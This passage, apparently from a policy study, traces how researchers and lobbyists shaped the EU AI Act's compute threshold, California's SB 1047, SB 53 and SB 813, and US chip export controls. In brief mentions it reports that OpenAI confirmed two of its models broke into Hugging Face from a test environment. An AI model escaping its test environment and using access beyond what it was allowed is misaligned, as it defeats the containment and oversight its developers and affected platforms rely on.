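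The Parliament took longer. Its members had debated general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. In March 2023 the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that many of the activities this would cover were not risky. Researchers outside the Parliament also wanted broad coverage. More than 50 people and organisations signed an AI Now Institute brief against exempting general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, helped lead that effort.

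In June 2023 the Parliament settled on a separate set of duties for "foundation models". Developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. The Parliament took the term from a paper by Stanford researchers and largely followed their definition. The term lasted only six months, and the final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead.

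France, Germany and Italy resisted the Parliament's plan that autumn, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules for the models themselves. France had hopes for Mistral, a start-up founded in May 2023 whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also says that President Emmanuel Macron lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers. It mentions lobbying by LAION, a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI, so nonprofits were active on both sides.

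Negotiators reached a compromise on the Act on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call general-purpose AI one of the most controversial parts of the talks. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and it entered into force that August.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and cyberattacks. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

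The table compares the Act with the institute's draft of May 2022.

| Future of Life Institute's draft | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose systems by default | Yes, but the heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk |
| Give safety information to companies that build on the system | Partly: developers must document their models for these companies, with exceptions for open-source models |
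| Assess foreseeable misuse and new risks | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible | No |
| Get an independent assessment before sale | No |
| Register in a public database | No, but developers must notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |

The Act covered general-purpose models, as the institute wanted, but imposed only some of the duties it had sought. The institute failed to secure independent assessment, and supporters of audits later failed in California too. Microsoft had asked governments to remove references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

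### Where the threshold came from

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and 10^26 would take ten times as many. The compute used in training was growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which it would grow from the lower threshold to the higher in roughly 20 months.

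Proposals to measure compute for regulation came before proposals to use it to trigger rules. In their 2021 submission, Clarke and colleagues suggested that the Act's public database might one day record how much compute developers used. The Future of Life Institute included a graph of training compute in its 2022 paper, but none of the paper's draft articles relied on a numerical threshold.

Heim and Koessler could name only four papers that discussed governing AI through compute and suggested thresholds, two from 2023 and two from 2024. The earliest, *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold regulators might set. Because staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its authors, any influence it had on a government would be only a partial success for independent research.

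In October 2023 President Joe Biden's executive order on AI required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The paper used the same threshold, which is suggestive, but thresholds tend to be round numbers. If officials who had never seen the paper were equally likely to choose 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27, they would have picked the paper's figure one time in three. On that assumption, the match at most triples the odds that the paper influenced the choice.

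The EU's negotiators agreed on their threshold less than six weeks after Biden's order, so they may have taken the idea from Washington. It is less clear who proposed 10^25. By most estimates GPT-4 was above that figure, while no model then on the market had reached the American threshold of 10^26, so using that threshold would have meant the EU's strictest rules applied to no existing model.

A compute threshold also helped with the political dispute. It let the Parliament keep binding rules for the largest models while sparing European start-ups, since Mistral had released no model trained with close to 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler list the lighter burden on smaller companies as an advantage of compute thresholds, because compute rises with spending. Researchers had developed the idea mainly to identify dangerous models, but it may have succeeded in Brussels because it separated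 rich companies from poorer ones. Kingdon's theory leads one to expect that existing solutions will be attached to different problems in this way.

### What critics say about compute

The main objection to compute thresholds is that they don't directly measure danger, which is what the law is meant to address. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large one that writes marketing copy, and better methods let developers get the same abilities with less compute each year.

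Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They defend the threshold only as a first filter for deciding which models officials should look at, and say that tests of a model's capabilities should generally determine which safety measures it needs. Tests are better indicators of risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. On this view, the Act uses its threshold reasonably well, because crossing it mostly triggers duties to investigate and report.

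The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that using a single compute threshold departs from the Act's original technologically neutral approach. Enforcement is another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that governments rely on the figures developers report.

The Act's introductory text also counts compute that developers use to improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler thought this unnecessary, partly because such fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute. That was fair in 2024, but developers have since used far more compute for this later training, and the Act's broader definition now looks better.

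### Did the researchers make a difference?

The early campaigners had asked for rules on general-purpose models more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the Council's ambassadors had already approved the end of the exemption when it was released. ChatGPT alone therefore cannot explain why the Act covers these models. It better explains why they became so important in 2023. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised legislators. The Parliament would very probably have responded to ChatGPT even if no research group had published anything.

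Matching text between a paper and a later draft may not show that the paper influenced the draft. The institute's 2022 definition of a general-purpose system, including its list of examples from speech recognition to translation, repeats the Council's 2021 wording almost exactly. Software that compared the institute's paper with later drafts might wrongly attribute the Council's language to the institute. The institute also wrote that Voss had proposed a version of its idea in a parliamentary committee. It may have persuaded Voss, or Voss may have already agreed.

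In 2023 the Parliament wanted a "holistic value chain" approach, which would deal with problems early, whatever the model's eventual use. This description comes from Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, as summarized by Gstrein and colleagues. The approach resembles what Clarke and colleagues, ALLAI and the Future of Life Institute had been arguing for since 2021. Large companies disputed it. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The early groups may therefore have affected who had to comply more than whether the Act mentioned general-purpose AI at all. But Zenner's account does not show where the Parliament got the idea.

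Company lobbying is the strongest rival explanation for the concessions. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, up to the autumn, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies had largely prevented the rules that foundation models needed. But it published this in November 2023, before the final negotiations, and the Act as adopted imposes binding duties that those companies had tried to avoid or weaken.

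*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from Peking University that uses process tracing, attributes more influence to smaller companies. Wang argues that the EU institutions withstood the American companies until June 2023 and gave way after European start-ups such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha won over their own governments. This would explain why the opposition came from Paris and Berlin. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because national governments always have more say once trilogues begin. The Parliament had also abandoned its broadest proposal before June, while the American companies were lobbying it heavily.

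Parliamentary politics also mattered. A centre-right party disliked the high-risk label and left-wing members wanted more protection of fundamental rights, but both could accept a separate, tiered set of rules. Justo-Hanani's earlier finding that competition, EU institutions and domestic interests all contributed to EU regulation probably applies to this decision too.

The evidence that research influenced the Act is stronger for the compute threshold than for the decision to cover general-purpose models. Journalists and voters could see that ChatGPT needed attention, but few of them would have proposed a threshold based on floating-point operations. That idea had to come from someone with technical knowledge, and a small circle of researchers produced much of the published work on it. Research therefore more likely than not affected the form of the rule, though company staff and US officials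 may have brought the idea to Brussels.

The threshold also fits Kingdon's theory poorly. If ChatGPT opened the policy window, *Frontier AI Regulation* came out more than seven months after it opened and could still have influenced the Act. Øvald's revision of the theory fits better, because the EU took a year to turn its commitment to act into a finished text, which gave late research time to affect it.

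### The Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

The Act left many details to a code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write it, and they took comments from about 1,000 participants. The experts included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, first author on the paper that introduced the term "foundation model". The code came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

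This is the best evidence of researchers' influence in the Act's history, because they wrote the document themselves. It resembles the recombinant DNA case, except that the Commission chose the researchers, legislators had already decided on the duties, and no company has to sign the document.

The Commission later proposed changes to the AI Act as part of a campaign to simplify EU regulation. Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal followed complaints from businesses, and that critics of the resulting deal accused Europe of caving in to large technology companies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026.

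| Duties | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
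| AI literacy of staff | February 2025 | In force but weaker |

Legislators postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which had been at the centre of the Act since 2021. They left the general-purpose rules intact, although negotiators had nearly abandoned them in 2023. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office new powers to inspect and fine companies whose products use their own general-purpose models.

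The official explanation, given in the Parliament's text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is that technical standards and national preparations were late. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The general-purpose rules needed neither the standards nor the national preparations, because they had a finished code and a single regulator in Brussels. They also affected far fewer companies, several of which had already signed the code. If this explanation is right, the experts who finished the code on time may have done as much to preserve the rules as the campaigners who first asked for them.

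A rule can stay in the law and still have little effect. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July 2026, after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

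The threshold is more likely to change than the rules around it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although California later used the same number in SB 53. In Europe, the Commission can change the figure without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany want a higher threshold to help their own companies, and that Bengio also supports a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

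By April 2026 it still had not committed to a change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, a frontier model in 2026 would use 64 times as much as one in 2023. Keeping the same threshold would gradually extend the strictest duties to models well behind the frontier, including some from the European start-ups that the compromise had spared.

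## California, 2024 to 2026: one veto and two laws

The EU settled its rules for general-purpose models only once, but California allows a rough comparison because Governor Gavin Newsom decided on three bills about advanced AI in two years. Outside groups had worked on all three. He vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in September 2024, signed SB 53 a year later and signed SB 813 in September 2026. Since the same person made all three decisions, the outcomes probably differed because of the bills or the circumstances. Several things changed at once, so the comparison can't isolate one cause, but it can weaken some explanations.

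### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode, then called Encode Justice.

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have needed a safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the whole system down before training a model. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked that developers complied, and a new state board would have issued guidance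 and updated the definition of covered models.

If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a developer that had spent $100 million on computing, the maximum fine would have been $10 million for the first offence and $30 million for a repeat.

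OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. AI researchers were divided too, so Newsom could have cited eminent experts for either decision. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, a prominent AI entrepreneur, argued against it.

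Newsom gave three main reasons for his veto. He wrote that regulating only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards whether or not anyone was using a model for something risky. Finally, he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols.

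Newsom's first two objections cannot have been decisive on their own, because they apply equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, applies regardless of how people use a model, and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it covers small developers even less than SB 1047 did. Either Newsom changed his mind about compute thresholds, or he cared more about how much the law required of the companies above them.

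### The governor's expert group

Newsom asked three academic leaders for the analysis he wanted: Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of Carnegie, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had published an article against SB 1047 the month before the veto, so Newsom had reason to expect something milder than that bill. But the group also sought comments from people who had wanted something stronger. Bommasani and colleagues thank, among others, Bengio, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe, for comments on the draft of 18 March 2025.

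The final version, dated 17 June, took no position on any bill. It set out eight principles, most of them about getting better information. Developers should disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders should be able to check the claims, employees should be able to report dangers, and the state should collect reports of harm. The group also accepted thresholds as imperfect but necessary, which answered one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It counted simulations and lessons from other industries as evidence, along with harm that had already happened.

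### What SB 53 took from the report

The table compares the group's main recommendations with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| Expert group's recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish how they assess and reduce risks | Yes, for catastrophic risks and large developers |
| They should disclose more about how they acquire data | No |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for doing so | Developers must say whether they use outside evaluators but need not use any; no legal protection |
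| The law should protect whistleblowers who report dangers in good faith, even if nobody has broken a law | Partly: it protects employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors |
| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Yes: developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| The state should be able to update thresholds and replace the measures behind them | Partly: a state department recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them |
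| Thresholds should generally not depend on the size of the company | No: the heaviest duties depend on revenue |

The matches between the report and SB 53 overstate the group's influence, because SB 1047 already contained safety plans, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and the same compute threshold. Wiener could have kept all of these without reading the report. The addition of public incident reports is better evidence of influence. SB 1047 required reports from developers, the expert group recommended adding voluntary reports from users, and SB 53 lets any member of the public submit one.

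The clearest evidence of influence is an audit requirement that the legislature later removed. In July 2025, staff of the Assembly's privacy committee noticed that SB 53 lacked a "key element" of the expert report, the use of outside assessors, so the committee's amendments, which Wiener accepted, required annual independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for the hearing on 16 July, explains that the requirement would start only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. This was instrumental use of research, because the staff named the recommendation and added a provision to carry it out.

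Amendments of 5 September removed the audit duty after about seven weeks. The committee's second analysis lists the removal among changes meant "to address opposition concerns". As with New York's RAISE Act, the clause's absence wrongly suggests that the research had no effect. A committee added the duty because of the research, and opponents then persuaded the legislature to drop it.

The September amendments weakened outside scrutiny in other ways. Contractors, including external testers and auditors, lost their whistleblower protection. Developers no longer had to publish assessments of the risks from models they used internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they had already hurt someone. One change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than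 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

Both sides in these negotiations cited the expert group. The Assembly committee quotes a letter in which Anthropic praised SB 53 for putting "trust but verify" into practice without SB 1047's technical mandates. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations accurately quoted the group's warning against thresholds based on company size. They argued that small developers could build dangerous models too, and asked for rules based on a model's risk. Such rules would have covered more companies, but would also have stopped the law from singling out the largest ones.

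This is close to what the advocacy coalition framework predicts for a professional forum. People on both sides of the SB 1047 dispute had contributed to the report, and the two sides later argued about what it said on thresholds and disclosure. There is less evidence that anyone changed a core belief. The three associations still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further.

### From "regulatory markets" to Fathom

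The idea behind SB 813 is older than the expert group. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and published a revised version in 2023. A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a limit on a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators to write detailed rules. Every company covered would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to supervise them. The government would check whether the regulators were achieving the required results and revoke the licences of those that weren't.

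Private regulators could pay for technical staff and change their rules faster than a legislature can, but they might win clients by being lenient. To guard against this, Clark and Hadfield propose that the government monitor results. This works best for harms that happen often enough to count. If a regulator's job is to prevent a disaster that has never occurred, several years without one are weak evidence that it is doing well.

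Hadfield, an academic, helped review the California group's draft, and Clark, the proposal's other author, left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, sponsored a California bill built on a similar idea. Having the state license private bodies to oversee AI is unusual enough that the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. California legislators often reserve a bill number this way and replace the contents later. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), McNerney replaced them on 26 March, eight days after the expert group released its draft. The idea behind the new text was already six years old, so the draft was probably not its source.

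In the new version, California's attorney general would designate at least one private "multistakeholder regulatory organisation", which could then certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but if a certified product injured someone or damaged their property, the certificate would be a complete defence in court unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) strongly criticizes that reward. Its staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers that competed for business to lower their standards. The attorney general could not alter a certifier's plan, and the certifiers would audit their own independence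 from the industry.

Fathom also had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations could qualify as certifiers, and that it was one of them. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but a nonprofit that hopes to do the work a law creates is less independent than one that only recommends the law. Like the bail insurers who helped write Idaho's law on pretrial software, Fathom had both expertise and something to gain.

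McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could present evidence that it hadn't. The committee approved this version 10 to 0. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, which stopped it for the year.

### The 2026 rewrites

McNerney removed the liability provision altogether in January 2026. The new version gave a state commission the job of choosing private certifiers, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which could still certify models and withdraw the certificates. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom comparing IVOs with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules. The comparison left out that the board has power largely because securities law requires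 listed companies to publish audited accounts. SB 813 did not require AI companies to use an IVO.

Legislators had tried several times to require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (July 2026) lists earlier bills on health care, companion chatbots and frontier models that had once included audit requirements. None became law with that requirement intact. Trade associations argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no agreed standards. The committee's staff concluded that California first had to settle who could conduct an audit and how.

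SB 813 and a companion, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), were meant to do that. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, CIO Dive reports, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. By July 2026, SB 813 would have created a commission to write two standards, one for complying with state law and a higher one for going well beyond it. IVOs would have applied the higher standard.

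Encode asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members because the governor controlled most of the appointments. McNerney agreed to let the speaker of the Assembly and a Senate committee appoint one member each. Encode could then have reported a success and cited an official analysis as evidence, but in August legislators dropped the proposed commission, so the change had no effect.

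The final version gives the work to the existing Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how organisations can qualify as IVOs and when to suspend them, and it must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It does not have to write safety standards for AI models. Cost may explain this change, because the Assembly Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission would probably need tens of millions of dollars.

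Legislators also changed the independence rule in the last week. The 24 August version of the bill barred an IVO from depending financially on the company it assessed. Two days later they amended it to let a company pay an IVO the market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The later rule is more practical, since somebody has to pay for the assessments, but an IVO that wants repeat business still has a reason to please its clients.

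| Part of the idea | Clark and Hadfield | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government decides the results it wants | Yes | Only "acceptable" reduction of risk | No |
| State approves private overseers and can remove them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies must use an overseer | Yes | No | No |
| Overseers have power over products | Yes, through binding rules | They can certify products and withdraw certificates | No, they only assess |
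| Reason for a company to take part | Legal duty | Protection from most injury claims | Reputation, and a possible advantage in court |

Only the state's role in approving private experts survived in full. A small part of the liability proposal also remains, because a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that this could make companies feel obliged to get voluntary audits.

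The law may still lead to mandatory audits. If trade associations opposed them because there were no qualified auditors, a list of approved auditors would weaken that objection. Without waiting for such a list, the Illinois legislature passed a bill in May 2026 that required large frontier developers to undergo annual audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. A draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license IVOs.

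Fathom therefore has a strong claim to have put IVOs on California's agenda, but a much weaker claim to have got the policy it first wanted. California might have created some official list of approved assessors without Fathom, though, since AB 1405 had separately proposed a state register of AI auditors in 2025. At the final vote, the Senate's analysis named McNerney, not Fathom, as the source of the IVO bill, although ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* still called Fathom the sponsor.

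### Whether alarming events passed SB 813

The dates allow a simple test of whether sudden events explain the law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | McNerney turns SB 813 into an AI bill |
| 27 January 2026 | The Senate passes it, 31–7 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI confirms that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 24 and 26 August 2026 | Legislators remove the commission and narrow the bill |
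| 30 August 2026 | The Assembly passes it, 67–6, and the Senate agrees to the changes, 37–0 |
| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns and warns about AI |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |

The researcher's resignation cannot have affected the legislature, which had already voted. It could have affected Newsom, who signed SB 813 the day after it reached his desk. Sen. Jerry McNerney mentioned that week's warnings about powerful AI systems in his office's statement on the day of the signing, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But signing within a day suggests that Newsom's staff had already settled their view of the text, perhaps while legislators were rewriting it in August.

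The July incident is a more plausible influence. It didn't create the bill's support, since the Senate had already approved the bill by a large majority in January. But it may have helped the bill past the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 13 August, because an appropriations committee had stopped it the year before. Opposition in the Senate also fell between the two votes. In August, 37 of the 40 senators supported the bill, so at least four of the seven who had voted no in January probably voted yes.

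However, the bill had also become much weaker by then. Legislators had dropped the commission and its standards and added no duty on developers, which is not what one would expect if the incident had been the main reason for the extra votes. The bill's lower cost and weaker demands explain both its final content and its popularity, but the incident could explain only its popularity.

SB 813 partly fits Kingdon's theory. Its supporters had a proposal ready long before the summer's events and had revised it several times to meet objections. But the Senate passed it in January without any obvious policy window, which a bill that imposes no duties on companies may not need.

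### Why Newsom signed two of the three

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on developers | Prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | None |
| Outside checks | Mandatory audits | Optional | Optional |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | None |
| Anthropic | Cautious support, late | Support | Support, late |
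| Main opponents near the end | OpenAI, Google, Meta and others | Trade associations | Business Software Alliance |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed | Signed |

The support of an energetic research group cannot explain why SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 became law. Wiener wrote both bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both. SB 53 had a new third sponsor, the Secure AI Project, but nothing suggests that it made the difference. If these groups had stopped after the veto, they would have been counted as failures. A year later, with much the same staff and arguments, they could claim credit for a law.

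The best single explanation is that each bill required less than the one before. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a product, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their own plans and follow them. Anthropic pointed out that it and other leading developers already published similar documents. This helps explain why Newsom signed SB 53 even though it shared a supposed flaw with SB 1047.

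The effect of company support is hard to separate from the effect of weaker demands, because companies object less when a bill asks less of them. The concessions usually seem to have come before the support. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 describes the version after the September amendments, and Anthropic was not listed as a supporter of SB 813 in July 2026 but was by the end of August. Its support was also not enough on its own, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite it. The lack of united opposition from the largest companies probably mattered more than Anthropic's support.

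Federal policy changed between the first two decisions. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Biden's order on AI was in force and a federal institute was developing guidance, which the veto message mentioned. By the time he decided on SB 53, President Trump had revoked the order and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Newsom had written in 2024 that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, so federal inaction gave him a reason to sign a bill in 2025. It doesn't explain why SB 53 required incident reports but not audits.

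Election politics could have pushed Newsom toward a veto or a signature. He could not run for governor again, and many people expected him to run for president in 2028. A national candidate might want to please technology donors, some of whom were spending heavily on elections, or voters who wanted stricter rules. A moderate law might please both. This explanation is not very useful, because it fits either decision and nothing in the official record can test it.

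### Persuasion or cover

The expert group may have persuaded Newsom that a law based on disclosure was right. Or he may already have wanted a milder law, and used the group's report to protect himself from people who thought the veto too weak and from companies that wanted no law at all.

Three facts support the second account. Newsom had already written in the veto message that California must act, so the report can't have convinced him of that. He chose a known critic of SB 1047 to help lead the group. And he signed SB 53 even though he would have had reason to object to parts of it if he were simply following the experts. The bill lacked the audits the committee had added to carry out the group's advice, and it included a revenue threshold the group had warned against.

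New York's RAISE Act is another reason to doubt the report's influence. The state's legislature passed it in June 2025, shortly before the California group published its final report. Like California's law, the act required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislators therefore didn't need the finished report to write a similar law, although they could have read the March draft.

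There is also evidence that the group persuaded Newsom. It recommended outside evaluation and broad whistleblower protection, and a governor looking only for an excuse to do little wouldn't have wanted either. Its defence of thresholds may have answered an objection that Newsom sincerely held. In September 2026 he also signed SB 813, which returned to outside evaluation in a voluntary form. McNerney's office described the law as carrying out one of the group's main recommendations, but that is generous, because the group hadn't proposed that the state approve private evaluators, and Fathom's version of the idea had other origins.

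The report probably did more to make a compromise acceptable than to change Newsom's mind about regulating AI. That was still influence, because negotiations over SB 53 might have taken longer or failed without a document that Anthropic, the trade associations and the bill's author all accepted as a reference. The group's effect on the bill's details is easier to establish, since committee staff quoted its recommendations beside the provisions meant to carry them out.

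Someone with access to the governor's files could test the two accounts further. If the governor's staff had outlined a disclosure law before March 2025, that would be strong evidence that the report gave political support to an existing plan. If they changed a different plan after reading the draft, the scholars would deserve much more of the credit.

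## Washington, 2022 to 2026: chip controls, preemption and the frontier AI bills

An AI law is harder to pass in Congress than in California. A federal bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Much federal AI policy has instead come from executive orders and agency rules, which a later president can reverse. Independent research groups worked on three areas of federal policy: controls on selling AI chips to China, attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and proposals on frontier models, which multiplied in 2026.

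### Controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Researchers had recommended similar measures for almost three years. *The American AI Century*, a 2019 report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called for the United States and its allies to control exports of chipmaking equipment. In *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that large-scale AI needed specialised chips. The United States and a few allied democracies dominated the supply chain for these chips, which made export controls possible. In June 2022 another CSET report, *Silicon Twist*, identified 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchasing records and found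 that American companies had designed nearly all of them.

Kingdon's theory predicts this order of events, but officials had other sources for the idea. In 2020 the first Trump administration cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American tools. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chipmaking.

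Officials' public statements help little in choosing between these sources, because crediting a think tank would have added nothing to their case for the rule. Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible", which went further than the commission's advice. He cited the strategic environment, and the Commerce Department mainly cited Chinese weapons and surveillance.

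The rule's thresholds probably came from the specifications of Nvidia's A100 chip. The rule covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia then designed the A800 for China, with the same processing score but a link speed of 400, and the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test a year later.

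By 2022 some of the researchers had become officials. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had joined the White House in 2021, and Khan had joined the National Security Council. The people who designed the controls therefore almost certainly knew CSET's work, but it is hard to separate outside influence from ordinary staff work. The research probably did more to identify which technologies to restrict than to determine when officials acted or what limits they set.

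### How later decisions loosened the controls

| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed at first, restricted in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted until President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales |

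Trump's conditions were that the government receive 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China and 25% for the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against H200 sales with case-by-case review. The H200's performance score is more than three times the 2022 threshold, so the original limit no longer held for that generation of chips. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits, and the decision did not lift the controls on chipmaking equipment.

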